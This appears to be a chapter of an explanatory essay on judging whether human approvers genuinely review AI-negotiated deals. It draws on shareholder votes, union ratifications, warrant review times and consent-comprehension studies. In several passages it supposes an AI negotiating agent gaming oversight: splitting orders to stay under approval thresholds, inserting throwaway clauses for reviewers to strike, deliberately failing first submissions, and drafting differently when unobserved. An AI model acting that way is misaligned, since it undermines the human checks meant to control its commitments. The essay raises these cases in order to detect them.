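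In a later article under the same title, Becht, Polo and Rossi (2019) added an American comparison. US deals large enough to have needed a vote under the British rule cost the buyers' shareholders $210 billion. This is weaker evidence than the threshold test, because the two countries differ in much besides their voting rules. Under the American rules, managers can also avoid a vote. The New York Stock Exchange requires one if a company issues new shares equal to at least 20% of those outstanding, but an acquisition's size alone does not trigger one. When Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. As Becht and colleagues recount, Kraft changed the financing and no longer needed a vote. A record of American votes on acquisitions therefore contains mostly the deals that managers were willing to submit.

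Britain abolished the mandatory shareholder vote on most large acquisitions on 29 July 2024. Companies must now disclose information about these deals instead, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK listing reforms* notes that a vote is still required for reverse takeovers, in which the target is typically larger than the buyer. Slaughter and May's *In Depth Mergers and Acquisitions 18th Edition United Kingdom* says the change was meant to bring Britain into line with comparable markets and help its listed companies compete for assets. The second aim fits the evidence that buyers facing a vote lost deals to rivals without one. The FCA, the financial regulator, acknowledged during its consultation that the change "may mean more failures". Board Agenda's *London listing reforms to go ahead amid criticism* (2024) reports that the investor body ICGN was concerned about losing the vote.

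The repeal also helps separate the effect of the vote from that of the disclosure. If the threat of refusal held prices down, buyers' returns on deals just above 25% should have fallen towards those just below it since July 2024. If the higher returns came mostly from the extra information, they should have fallen less, depending on how much companies now disclose.

Companies that use AI negotiators could easily repeat the earlier study, since many already require a person's approval only above a certain sum. If an agent may commit up to $10,000 on its own, the company can compare the terms it gets at $9,500 with those at $10,500, where a manager has to sign. It should first check for an unusual number of orders just under $10,000, because the agent or its users may have been splitting orders to avoid needing approval.

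### Union members who vote no

Union ratification is the closest long-established human parallel to approving a deal that an AI agent has negotiated. Members vote on a tentative agreement that their officers negotiated and that sets the members' own wages and working hours. They reject these agreements often enough for researchers to study what happens after a rejection.

*Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967) contains the most detailed historical record of rejections. William Simkin ran the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a US agency that helps employers and unions settle disputes. For each dispute in which a mediator attended the bargaining, the agency's mediators recorded whether union members had rejected at least one tentative agreement. The share of disputes with a rejection rose from 8.7% in fiscal year 1964 to 10.0% in 1965, 11.7% in 1966 and 14.2% in 1967. In the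 last two years combined, members rejected an agreement in 1,937 of 15,029 disputes.

These were the hardest negotiations, and Simkin warned that the rate for all American bargaining would be much lower. He gave an example in which this selection reverses a comparison between two unions. One union settles 80% of its contracts without a mediator or a rejection, and its members reject deals in 15% of the rest, for an overall rate of 3%. The other settles 40% that way, and its members reject deals in 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 6%. The second union looks better in the agency's records, although its overall rejection rate is twice as high.

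The agency struggled to decide which votes to count as rejections. It tried to exclude votes in which union officers brought members an employer's offer and urged them to vote against it, because the officers had made no agreement for members to reject. But there was a wide range of cases between these and deals that a united committee enthusiastically backed. Some committees called an agreement acceptable "if the membership approves" and made no recommendation. Simkin estimated that unclear cases had inflated the totals by about 5%. Correcting for this would lower the 1967 rate from 14.2% to about 13.5%.

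The agency then sent its mediators a questionnaire on the cases they had handled, and received answers covering about 80% of the refusals. Wages played a major part in 84% of these, but many of the causes lay partly outside the draft. The most common, in 425 of about 1,520 cases, was that members compared the draft with agreements workers elsewhere had won. Politics within the union contributed to 310, as when a faction opposed a deal because its rivals had negotiated it. In 184, members were reacting to the company's earlier behaviour. Members who vote down a contract to punish their leaders are not rubber-stamping it, but their refusal is weak evidence that the contract was bad.

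Voting patterns within a single union support the same conclusion. Cappelli and Sterling (1988), in *Union Bargaining Decisions and Contract Ratifications*, compared plants voting on the 1982 and 1984 agreements between American carmakers and the United Auto Workers. Workers more vulnerable to layoffs were more likely to approve, as the bargaining models predict for people with a bad fallback. Other things being equal, plants with poor labour relations tended to vote against, which shows that ratifiers were responding to something other than the terms. Workers in different plants were voting on the same agreements, so the quality of the draft can't explain either difference.

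### What a refusal wins

If ratifiers refuse bad drafts and negotiators then improve them, the final terms should be better than the rejected ones. Simkin (1967) had mediators estimate the monetary difference for 1,543 cases.

| Final agreement compared with the first rejected one | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Same agreement, accepted later | 14% |
| Rearranged at no extra cost | 19% |
| Gain of less than one cent an hour per year | 14% |
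| Gain of one cent an hour per year or more | 53% |

A cent an hour is about $20 over a year of full-time work. Simkin thought that, allowing for wrongly recorded cases, the split between those who gained that much and those who gained little or nothing was closer to even.

In 61.7% of the cases there was no strike, so refusing meant little more for members than further meetings and another ballot. Where a strike began or continued and members gained less than a cent an hour, they struck for an average of 19 extra days. Simkin concluded that few, if any, of those refusals had left members better off financially. The refusals may still have been genuine. A person who loses nearly three weeks' wages by refusing is less likely to be doing it for show than one who loses an evening, though members may not have known when they voted how much they would lose.

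A better second offer doesn't prove that the first deal was unacceptable. Mediators reported that managers sometimes held something back because they feared a rejection. If a company is willing to pay 10 cents more but offers 7 because it expects members to reject the first deal, members have to reject it to get the other 3. Once both sides expect this, rejection rates can rise without members reading any more carefully.

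Simkin also asked mediators whether each refusal had been "a tactical maneuver on the part of the union", and they answered yes in 25% of cases and no in 75%. They were well placed to know what had happened at the bargaining table, but almost none had attended the members' meetings, and they had often helped shape the deals that members rejected. Simkin raised the possibility that some were looking for a scapegoat. In just half of the cases they called tactical, mediators also believed that the union's leaders had failed to recommend the deal. Their notes often blamed groups within the union instead. The 25% is therefore informed opinion, and mediators and members may differ on what counts as tactical.

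In rare cases, union leaders and managers took this tactic further by informally agreeing on a settlement they knew members would reject, in order to "get the rejection out of the way" before bargaining seriously. Members sincerely rejected a bad draft, so even a perfect measure of their responsiveness would not have detected that the negotiators had made it bad on purpose to use up a refusal. An AI agent whose drafts always fail on the first submission and pass on the second would deserve suspicion of the same tactic.

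Union members continued to reject agreements after the 1960s. *Labor contract negotiations in the airline industry* (von Nordenflycht and Kochan, 2003) covers 199 American airline contracts negotiated between 1982 and 2002. Members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 19% of these negotiations. The sample was not limited to disputes with a mediator, although it leaned towards larger airlines, where talks take longer. Contracts with a rejection took 18.5 months to conclude, compared with 13.0 for the others. Renegotiation accounts for some of that gap, but difficult negotiations are probably both slower and more likely to produce a deal that members dislike.

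Evidence for the 2020s consists mostly of individual votes. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes a December 2022 meeting where executives from large unionised companies complained that members kept rejecting tentative agreements, sometimes several times. Their complaint suggests a change but isn't enough to establish a rate. Axios' *Rail union rejects Biden-brokered labor deal, raising prospect of a strike* (2022) notes that workers at the tractor maker John Deere had voted down two contracts in 2021 before accepting a third. CKOM reported that 61% of voting members of a health workers' union in Quebec rejected a deal their leaders had endorsed, on a turnout of 77%.

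All About Work's *Ratification* describes a Canadian port dispute in which a council representing the union's local branches refused the first tentative agreement and approved the second. The members then rejected the second agreement and accepted a later version. Had the council's approval been final, the record would have shown an agreement refused once, improved and ratified, but not that most of the voting members still objected. When a manager ratifies for a company, there is usually no second vote to reveal such a disagreement between ratifier and principal.

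A count of refusals also does not show how close each decision was. In November 2022, two American rail unions announced results on a deal that President Biden's administration had helped to broker. MPR News' *Largest rail union rejects contract, stoking fears of a strike* (2022) gives 53.5% in favour at one and 50.87% against at the other. The shares voting yes differed by less than five percentage points, but one vote is recorded as an approval and the other as a refusal. In December, Congress imposed the agreement on all the unions, including those whose members had voted it down. Members of the unions that refused met two of the three conditions for genuine ratification, since they could judge the terms and would refuse a deal they disliked, but they lacked the power to make their refusal binding.

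A 2025 strike at Boeing's military aircraft factories in St. Louis raised the question of what counts as ratification. In September, union officers wrote their own contract without consulting the company and had the members approve it. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms* (2025) calls this a "pre-ratified proposal". The vote was a bargaining move, meant to show Boeing which terms would end the strike, but Boeing refused to consider the proposal. In October, members rejected Boeing's fourth offer by 51% to 49%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Defense Workers Reject Latest Offer, Extending Strike* (2025). A careless count of ratification votes would record one approval and one rejection, though perhaps neither vote was on a draft that negotiators for both sides had agreed to.

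These rates can't serve as a target for purchasing managers, whose agents may bring back far fewer bad drafts. But companies can borrow Simkin's follow-up by recording, for each refused draft, what changed before approval, what the change was worth and what the delay cost.

### Weighing amendments

Parliaments pose the same problem in a more extreme form, since some almost never vote down a government bill. Around 1970 the political scientist Jean Blondel proposed looking at what happens to bills before the vote. He called a legislature's capacity to slow or change government bills its "viscosity". When viscosity is low, bills pass quickly, with little debate and few amendments. The idea carries over to contracts fairly easily, but time and amendments both need interpretation, since a bill can stall because members are absent, and a long debate can leave every clause intact.

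China's National People's Congress is the usual example of a rubber-stamp parliament. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020), Rory Truex found that nearly half of the laws he studied missed the deadlines in the official legislative plans, so Chinese lawmaking is much less smooth than the final votes suggest. But a delay may come from disagreement among ministries, party bodies or interest groups, and does not necessarily mean that the deputies who vote on the bill are resisting it.

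Ben Noble's *Authoritarian Amendments* (2020) argues that changes to government bills in post-Soviet Russia's State Duma often reflect disputes within the executive that continue after a bill reaches parliament. Anyone counting amendments would credit the legislature with influence that belonged to rival ministries. In a company, the equivalent would be a draft that changes during a manager's review because the finance and legal departments are arguing over it, while she waits to sign whatever they agree on.

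Amendment records can also understate the influence of the people asked to ratify. In Britain, the government itself proposes most of the successful amendments to its bills. Meg Russell, Daniel Gover and Kristina Wollter (2016), in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?*, traced more than 4,000 amendments to twelve bills back to their origins and found that many of the government's substantive changes answered points that members of Parliament had raised earlier. A contract log has the same weakness if it credits the AI agent with every clause the agent rewrites after a manager complains.

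Tracing amendments to their origin shows who caused a change, but in a count, a corrected comma still counts as much as a deleted price clause. Weighting each change by its importance would address this. In contracts, money often provides a workable scale, as it did for Simkin. Suppose one purchasing manager amends 40 of 200 drafts. In 36 she only corrects the format of the delivery address, and in four she removes a clause that would have cost $30,000. A colleague amends only 10 of 200 similar drafts but removes such a clause each time. The first manager has the higher amendment rate, 20% against 5%, but she saved $120,000 while her colleague saved $300,000.

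Weighting guards against trivial amendments, but a drafter can exploit it by inserting a clause that nobody expects to survive, such as a $30,000 cancellation fee, so that the reviewer can strike it out. The reviewer gets credit for a valuable catch, the drafter loses nothing, and the rest of the draft may receive less scrutiny because the review already seems to have worked. Managers who held back part of a wage offer until members had refused once did something similar. The members' gain on paper included money that the company had been ready to pay from the start.

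To find such clauses, a company needs a comparison that does not depend on the draft the reviewer received. It can compare the signed terms with the market price or with similar deals that nobody reviewed. If reviewed contracts end up no better than unreviewed ones, the $300,000 of struck-out fees was probably padding. The company can also check what the same agent proposes when no person will see the draft. A cancellation fee that appears only in drafts sent to the manager was probably included for her to remove.

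## Logs of time spent reviewing

Approval software usually records review time automatically, so the data is easy to collect, but it is also easy to misread. The purchasing manager could have read the half-page summary carefully in her forty seconds. If the log had shown forty minutes, some of that time might have been a lunch break.

Some of the best data on review times comes from search warrants in Utah. To search a home or phone, American police usually need a judge to agree that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime there. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and the judge approves or denies the request without hearing from the person whose property would be searched.

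### Three minutes for a warrant

de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that 119 judges handled in Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system starts a clock when the judge opens the affidavit. It stops the clock when the judge submits an approved warrant or denies the application and gives a reason. The times below are in minutes and seconds.

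| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that were withdrawn. The electronic system probably isn't why they were fast. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

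The median approved affidavit had 979 words. Adults silently read non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, so reading all of it would take just over four minutes. Skimming it at 650 words a minute, which greatly reduces comprehension, would take a minute and a half. The typical approval therefore left time to skim the whole affidavit but not to read it at an ordinary pace.

Many approvals were too fast even for skimming. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, so reading it all in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant named neither an owner nor a place, so on its face it covered any phone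 that fitted the description.

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to approve. The correlation between length and approval time was only 0.069, which means length accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in time. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this suggests "a perfunctory reading".

That may be too strong. A few extreme values can distort a correlation of this kind, and the data still included an approval that took 43 hours. A plot limited to reviews of ten minutes or less shows no clear pattern either, but in a regression that controls for the type of warrant, judge, district and date, every ten extra words added about one second to the review time.

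One second per ten words is 600 words a minute. Judges would produce that average if they all skimmed every affidavit, but also if they read 40% in full at an ordinary speed and left the other 60% unread, spending the same time on each of those whatever its length.

### The judges' objections

When de Figueiredo and colleagues presented early results, judges and others objected that many warrants need little attention. Requests for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, for example, are nearly identical and urgent, because alcohol leaves the blood. Officers also submit near-copies of one affidavit for several suspects in the same crime, and a judge who gets a corrected application back may need to check only the correction. The researchers removed each of these groups from the analysis in turn.

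| Approvals included | Number | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 29,809 | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving cases | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits at least 90% similar to another | 15,967 | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 |

None of these changes moved the median by more than 21 seconds. Removing the near-copies even lowered it, partly because longer affidavits were more likely to be near-copies.

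Another objection was that judges can safely skip boilerplate, such as the officer's account of his own qualifications. De Figueiredo and colleagues used a language model to pick out the passages stating the facts of the case. These had a median length of 465 words, and the correlation between their length and review time was 0.066, no stronger than before. Some approvals were too quick for a judge to have read even the facts.

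The objection still weakens the headline figure considerably. Reading 465 words at an ordinary speed takes just under two minutes, well within the median of 2:50, so the median alone is not evidence that judges approved typical warrants without reading the part that mattered. The fastest approvals are better evidence. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, and the affidavits for these had a median of 1,008 words, no shorter than the rest.

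The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and 40 of those that judges had approved within a minute. Most of the 231 seemed justified, but several had little or no factual basis for the search or covered too many people or places. The article doesn't give the share of faulty warrants in each group, so readers can't tell whether the fast approvals were worse. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the judges are not pure rubber stamps, since they deny some applications and differ widely in how many they approve, but that they probably miss faults that aren't obvious.

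The recorded times are best treated as upper bounds on review time, because the clock also ran while a judge edited the warrant, answered the phone or slept. The longest entry lasted 126 days. The log could understate review time in two ways. Some judges reported that the system had thrown them out during a review, and the researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock but could not rule it out. A reviewer can also consider a case before opening the file. Utah judges occasionally spoke to the officer before deciding, and a purchasing manager may have discussed a draft with the legal department the day before.

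### Documents that nobody opens

A log can also show that someone never opened a document. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

One argument against regulating such contracts is that a minority of careful readers can keep the terms fair for everyone, because sellers don't want to lose them. This requires enough readers. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, since finding them online takes almost no effort. Displaying a licence more prominently has made almost no difference to how many software shoppers open it. Those who do open it are as likely to buy when the terms are one-sided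 as when they are fair, so the time they spend on the page doesn't change their decision.

Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry used download logs to study whether investors research a company before voting their shares. A missing download is weaker evidence of an uninformed decision here than in the software study, because a fund manager may get the same facts from a proxy adviser or a data service, while a shopper who never opens a licence has few other ways to learn what it says. A download shows only that someone at the fund obtained the document, possibly with a program that collects every filing automatically. Higher downloads before contested votes than before routine ones would be stronger evidence that a fund does research.

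### The 1.2-second review

The news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to identify claims that did not meet its requirements. The doctors were therefore ratifying proposed refusals, so rubber-stamping would mean denying every claim the process identified.

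At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A typical reader gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, doctors cannot have read most of the patients' files. But a doctor who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim could have spent a minute checking a list of 50 claims before rejecting them all, or spent that minute pressing a button 50 times without looking.

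Cigna called the report misleading. In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it described PxDx as a simple process, without AI or algorithms, for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. If the process only checks whether a procedure matches a diagnosis on an approved list, whoever wrote the list made the important medical judgement. Reading each file might then add little in most cases, though it could still matter for a patient with an unusual reason for the test.

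Patients sued, but the litigation has so far established much less than the widely cited figure might suggest. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna allowed its doctors to "sign off on the denials in batches". In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied this but admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all claims by three of the six plaintiffs. Courthouse News reported that he let some claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He was deciding whether the allegations could support a lawsuit, not whether they were true.

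The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were questioning its witnesses. The filing mentions no finding on how long doctors spent on each claim, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027. The 1.2 seconds was therefore still a reported figure that no court had tested. Whether a short review time can prove a breach of the law is a separate question.

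### From minutes to evidence

A company can start by calculating a reading floor, the least time in which someone could read a document, by dividing the word count by a reading speed. For a 10,000-word contract, the floor is 42 minutes at 238 words a minute and about 15 minutes at 650. A manager who approves the contract in four minutes has not read all of it.

A reviewer who approves an agreement quickly may still have reviewed it properly. If software marks the 600 words that differ from the company's standard contract, she can read them in two and a half minutes and spend the rest of the logged time thinking. The company should decide in advance which text a reviewer has to read. Otherwise, anyone accused of haste can claim afterwards that only a few lines mattered.

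A minimum reading time can also be calculated for a whole workload. Sixty full contracts a day would take 42 hours to read at an ordinary speed. A company that assigns that many to one manager has made it impossible for her to read them in full, so her short review times are weak evidence about how diligent she is.

Some reviewers may be fast because they are skilled. In Utah, judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers reviewed warrants more than two minutes faster on average than other judges, after allowing for other differences. They may know from experience where warrants tend to fail, although the study can't show that this is the reason.

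Spending more time on a document helps a reviewer catch only the faults that can be detected by reading it. Before police killed Breonna Taylor in her Louisville home in 2020, a judge had approved a warrant to enter without knocking, reportedly one of five such warrants signed in twelve minutes. de Figueiredo and colleagues write that the affidavit contained little or no evidence to justify entering that way, which a careful reader could have noticed. They also write that investigations found the officers had lied under oath. A longer reading of the affidavit would not have exposed a convincing lie.

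The variation in review time between drafts is more informative than the average. Suppose two managers each review 160 routine renewals and 40 contracts with new suppliers. One spends 3 minutes on each renewal and 28 on each new contract. The other spends 8 minutes on everything. Both average 8 minutes, but only the first spends longer on the drafts that are more likely to contain something unexpected. The second could be reading the same summary page each time, or waiting until enough time has passed to approve the draft.

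To test for this, a company can check whether review time rises with three features of a draft:

- Length is the easiest to measure, but it should count only the text that the reviewer was supposed to read.
- Novelty can be estimated by comparing a draft's wording with earlier contracts, as de Figueiredo and colleagues did with affidavits. In their regression, having a near-identical counterpart made no statistically significant difference to approval time.
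- Stakes include the sum of money, the duration and how hard the contract is to leave. Utah's judges took a median of 3:17 over warrants that concerned only violent crime and 3:22 over those that concerned only property crime, with affidavits of similar length. But the seriousness of a crime is only a rough guide to how intrusive a search will be.

The comparison should also allow for a draft's place in the queue, since reviewers may catch fewer faults late in a session.

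Another check is whether refusals take longer than approvals. In Utah, judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one, even though one missing element is enough for a denial and an approval requires confirming all of them. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. If so, judges slow down when they notice something unusual, which a judge who was purely rubber-stamping would not do. They could still miss any fault that looks normal at first glance.

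Part of the gap may arise because judges had to give a reason for a denial before the clock stopped. Denied applications may also have been longer or more complicated, which the researchers could not check because they had no copies of the denied affidavits. A company can avoid both problems by keeping refused drafts and recording when the reviewer first marks a clause as a problem, before she explains why.

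### Padding the clock

If managers know that their employer tracks review time, the easiest response is to open a contract, do something else and approve it later. The employer can also make reviews look more thorough by publishing the mean time instead of the median. In Utah's courts, the mean review lasted 22 minutes and 45 seconds, more than seven times the median, because a few applications stayed open for days or months. After the researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours, the mean fell to about nine minutes.

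Some employers might install a timer that keeps the "approve" button locked for five minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a timer would make police officers wait longer but might not change how long judges spend reviewing. The log would also record five minutes for both someone who needs one minute and someone who needs four, so it would no longer separate easy drafts from difficult ones. A cluster of approvals within seconds of the button unlocking suggests that people are waiting for the timer.

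If a manager approves a batch of 50 drafts with one click after a minute, the software can record 1.2 seconds for each draft or a full minute for each, but neither number describes what she did. The log should record the batch as a single entry, with its size and total time. Group approval may be sensible for 50 identical renewals at last year's price, but it is not sensible for 50 unrelated contracts.

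An organisation can also send drafts to whoever approves them most readily. Utah police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. A company's drafts could similarly end up with the quickest approver, so auditors should check who chose the reviewer.

Adding up the recorded times reveals the most obviously inflated logs. Suppose a manager's log shows 42 minutes on each of 60 contracts in an eight-hour day. That totals 42 hours, so the manager must have had several contracts open at once. Counting overlapping periods only once leaves at most eight hours, or an average of eight minutes per contract.

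A link between review time and draft length is easy to fake, because a simple script could hold every draft open for exactly the minimum time needed to read it. A link between review time and unusual content is harder to fake by hand, because the manager has to know that a contract has a strange indexation clause on page 22 to spend longer on it. Recording time page by page makes this test more precise, since she should slow down on page 22 when the clause is new but not when it is standard. However, if software highlights the clause, she can linger on the page without thinking about what the clause says.

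De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits instead of a timer, with other judges going over a reviewer's past decisions. A company could do the same with a sample of quick and slow approvals of similar contracts, without telling the auditors which were which. If the auditors find as many missed faults in the contracts that took forty minutes as in those that took forty seconds, the extra time did not protect the company.

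## Tests of what ratifiers understand

A log can show that the purchasing manager had the carton contract open for forty minutes, but not what she understood. To find that out, her company has to ask her. An auditor could pick some of the drafts she approved last week, ask her about their terms and effects, and score her answers.

Many organisations instead require reviewers to pass a test of such questions before they can approve anything. This may teach reviewers something, but it is a poor measure of their understanding. Everyone who approves has passed, so the scores no longer separate careful reviewers from careless ones, and anyone who wants the deal to go through has a reason to help the reviewer pass. Asking the questions afterwards, about approvals chosen at random, reduces both problems.

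### What to ask

Take the clause on page 22 that ties the price to the supplier's own index. An auditor can ask about it in four ways:

- A recognition question lists possible answers: "Is the price fixed, linked to an index, or open to renegotiation?"
- A recall question lists none: "What could change the price during the contract?"
- An application question describes a new case: "The supplier's index rises 8% in March. What happens to our price in April?"
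- A question about what the company gave up asks what it can no longer do: "If the new price is too high, can we refuse to pay it?"

Recognition questions are the easiest to mark, but also the easiest to answer correctly by guessing. Recall questions show whether the manager remembers the clause without a prompt, but she could recite it and still not realise that it lets the supplier set the price. Application questions and questions about what the company gave up test most directly whether she genuinely agreed to the deal, because she can't object to an effect she doesn't foresee.

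People do badly on such questions when they read contracts as they normally do. *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roseanna Sommers gave people a 28-page bank account agreement. One clause sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Fewer than 5% of readers recalled that the agreement mentioned arbitration, and fewer than 1% fully understood what the clause meant for them. The experiment can't distinguish people who skipped the clause from people who read it and misunderstood it.

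### Patients who have already signed

Medicine has the most evidence, because researchers have questioned patients about consent forms for decades. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who were asked to join a clinical trial or whose children were asked to join one.

| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
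| --- | --- |
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the trial | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Whether they could get other treatment if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| That chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

A single average would hide the differences between these elements. A patient who knows everything in the table except the last row would score 88% but might still believe that a doctor had chosen the treatment to suit her. The figures are also imprecise because the studies disagreed widely. The true average for placebos could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 68%.

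How researchers asked also affected the results. Participants seemed to understand the trial's purpose and their right to withdraw less well when they had to answer in their own words. Tam and colleagues suggest that lists of possible answers may make understanding look better than it is. Fewer participants could name a risk when they were tested later. An auditor should therefore question the manager within a day or so of her approval, and start with open-ended questions.

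Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies whose questionnaires they could inspect. The share of participants who understood that chance decided their treatment ranged from 10% to 96%. Each figure came from different patients, trials and questions, so a company would learn little by comparing its managers' scores with another company's.

Participants in all but one of these studies answered from memory. In the other, patients could search the consent form, and the share who answered correctly about the trial's benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage. An audit of past approvals should not let the manager consult the draft, because she could look up a clause she had never read when she signed.

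Asking people whether they understood is much less useful. In an Argentine study in the same review, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when tested. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* found that most patients at one cancer centre thought they understood well, although 20% could not correctly name their diagnosis.

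### A kidney for an account

Patients who misunderstood a trial might still have joined it if they had understood it better. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested what people would accept without reading by inventing a social network called NameDrop, with terms that nobody would want. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016) summarises the first experiment, which offered 543 people an account. The terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this clause and another about sharing their data with employers and a US spy agency.

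Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. The terms required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. They appeared on every participant's screen, and 83.4% accepted them. When the researchers asked an open question about any concerns, four people mentioned the kidney.

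The acceptance rate is stronger evidence than the count of people who missed the kidney clause, because that count would include anyone who saw the clause, took it for a joke and didn't mention it. Participants also believed they were evaluating a new site and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to read than someone signing a five-year supply contract.

Rejecting the terms was weak evidence of scrutiny. Of the 500 participants, 83 (16.6%) rejected them, but only four participants mentioned the kidney, so at least 79 of the 83 gave no sign of having noticed the worst clause in the document. Those who rejected the terms also spent no longer on them than those who accepted.

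### When the document is at fault

A low comprehension score may reflect a badly written draft instead of a careless reader. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested this for the US Federal Trade Commission with 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Half of them answered questions about two invented loans while looking at the disclosure forms then in use. The other half did so while looking at a prototype that put all the main costs on one page in plain language.

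| What borrowers had to identify | Wrong with the existing forms | Wrong with the prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| The cheaper of two loans | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

Borrowers answered an average of 61% of questions correctly with the existing forms and 80% with the prototype. If a manager scores badly on a contract, her company should therefore check how other reviewers score on it before blaming her. Even with the prototype, three in ten borrowers did not notice that the loan ended with a large payment, which could lead someone to lose a home. A tester had told these borrowers to look, so borrowers signing real papers may notice less.

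Reading a contract can make people less accurate about what it covers. Schwarcz and colleagues asked about 2,500 American homeowners whether a typical home insurance policy would cover losses such as a collapsed deck. Only some participants saw the relevant policy wording. The wording improved accuracy in three of the seven cases, made no significant difference in one, and lowered accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points in the other three. People who saw it were also more confident in their answers.

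Schwarcz and colleagues suspect, though their data can't confirm it, that people stopped reading carefully once they thought they had the answer. In the cases where the wording did harm, the opening lines suggested one answer and a later exclusion reversed it. A manager could make the same mistake with a contract that fixes prices on page 3 and lists the exceptions on page 22. Asking her to repeat page 3 would not reveal the error, but an application question would.

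A company can use the same kind of comparison group as this experiment. Suppose the manager answers 70% of the questions about a draft correctly, and colleagues who have never seen the draft score 55% because they know the carton trade. Her review then added only about 15 points to what she could have guessed from experience.

The auditor also needs the right answers, which can be hard to determine. Schwarcz and colleagues settled theirs by combining their own expertise and then checking with several AI systems. In one case, an OpenAI model identified coverage issues that the authors, who include specialists in insurance law, had initially missed.

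### Summaries written by AI

Few managers will read a thirty-page contract if the software offers them a half-page summary. Research on AI summaries has mostly tested the summaries themselves, not what people learn about a contract from them. Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* reproduces the abstract of a study in which AI models shortened consumer contracts by 49% and made college-level texts readable for ten-year-olds. The models kept most of the essential information but sometimes miscommunicated legal terms. Auditors therefore have to write their questions from the contract, because a manager who has absorbed a summary's mistakes will get full marks on questions written from that summary.

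*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment whose design would suit contracts. The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or AI-simplified versions, in law and five other subjects, and then tested them with multiple-choice questions. But their model was built to lose as little content as possible, while a half-page summary of a long contract has to leave most of it out. So a test of contract summaries would need to include questions about the omitted clauses.

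Summaries may also affect how willing people are to sign. *Do you trust me now?*, from the Terry College of Business, reports five experiments in which consumers saw terms of use with or without plain-language summaries. The summaries increased trust in the company by making the terms feel easier to read, but reduced it by helping people understand them better. A manager who finds a draft easy to read may therefore be more inclined to approve it, whatever it contains.

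### Does understanding change the decision?

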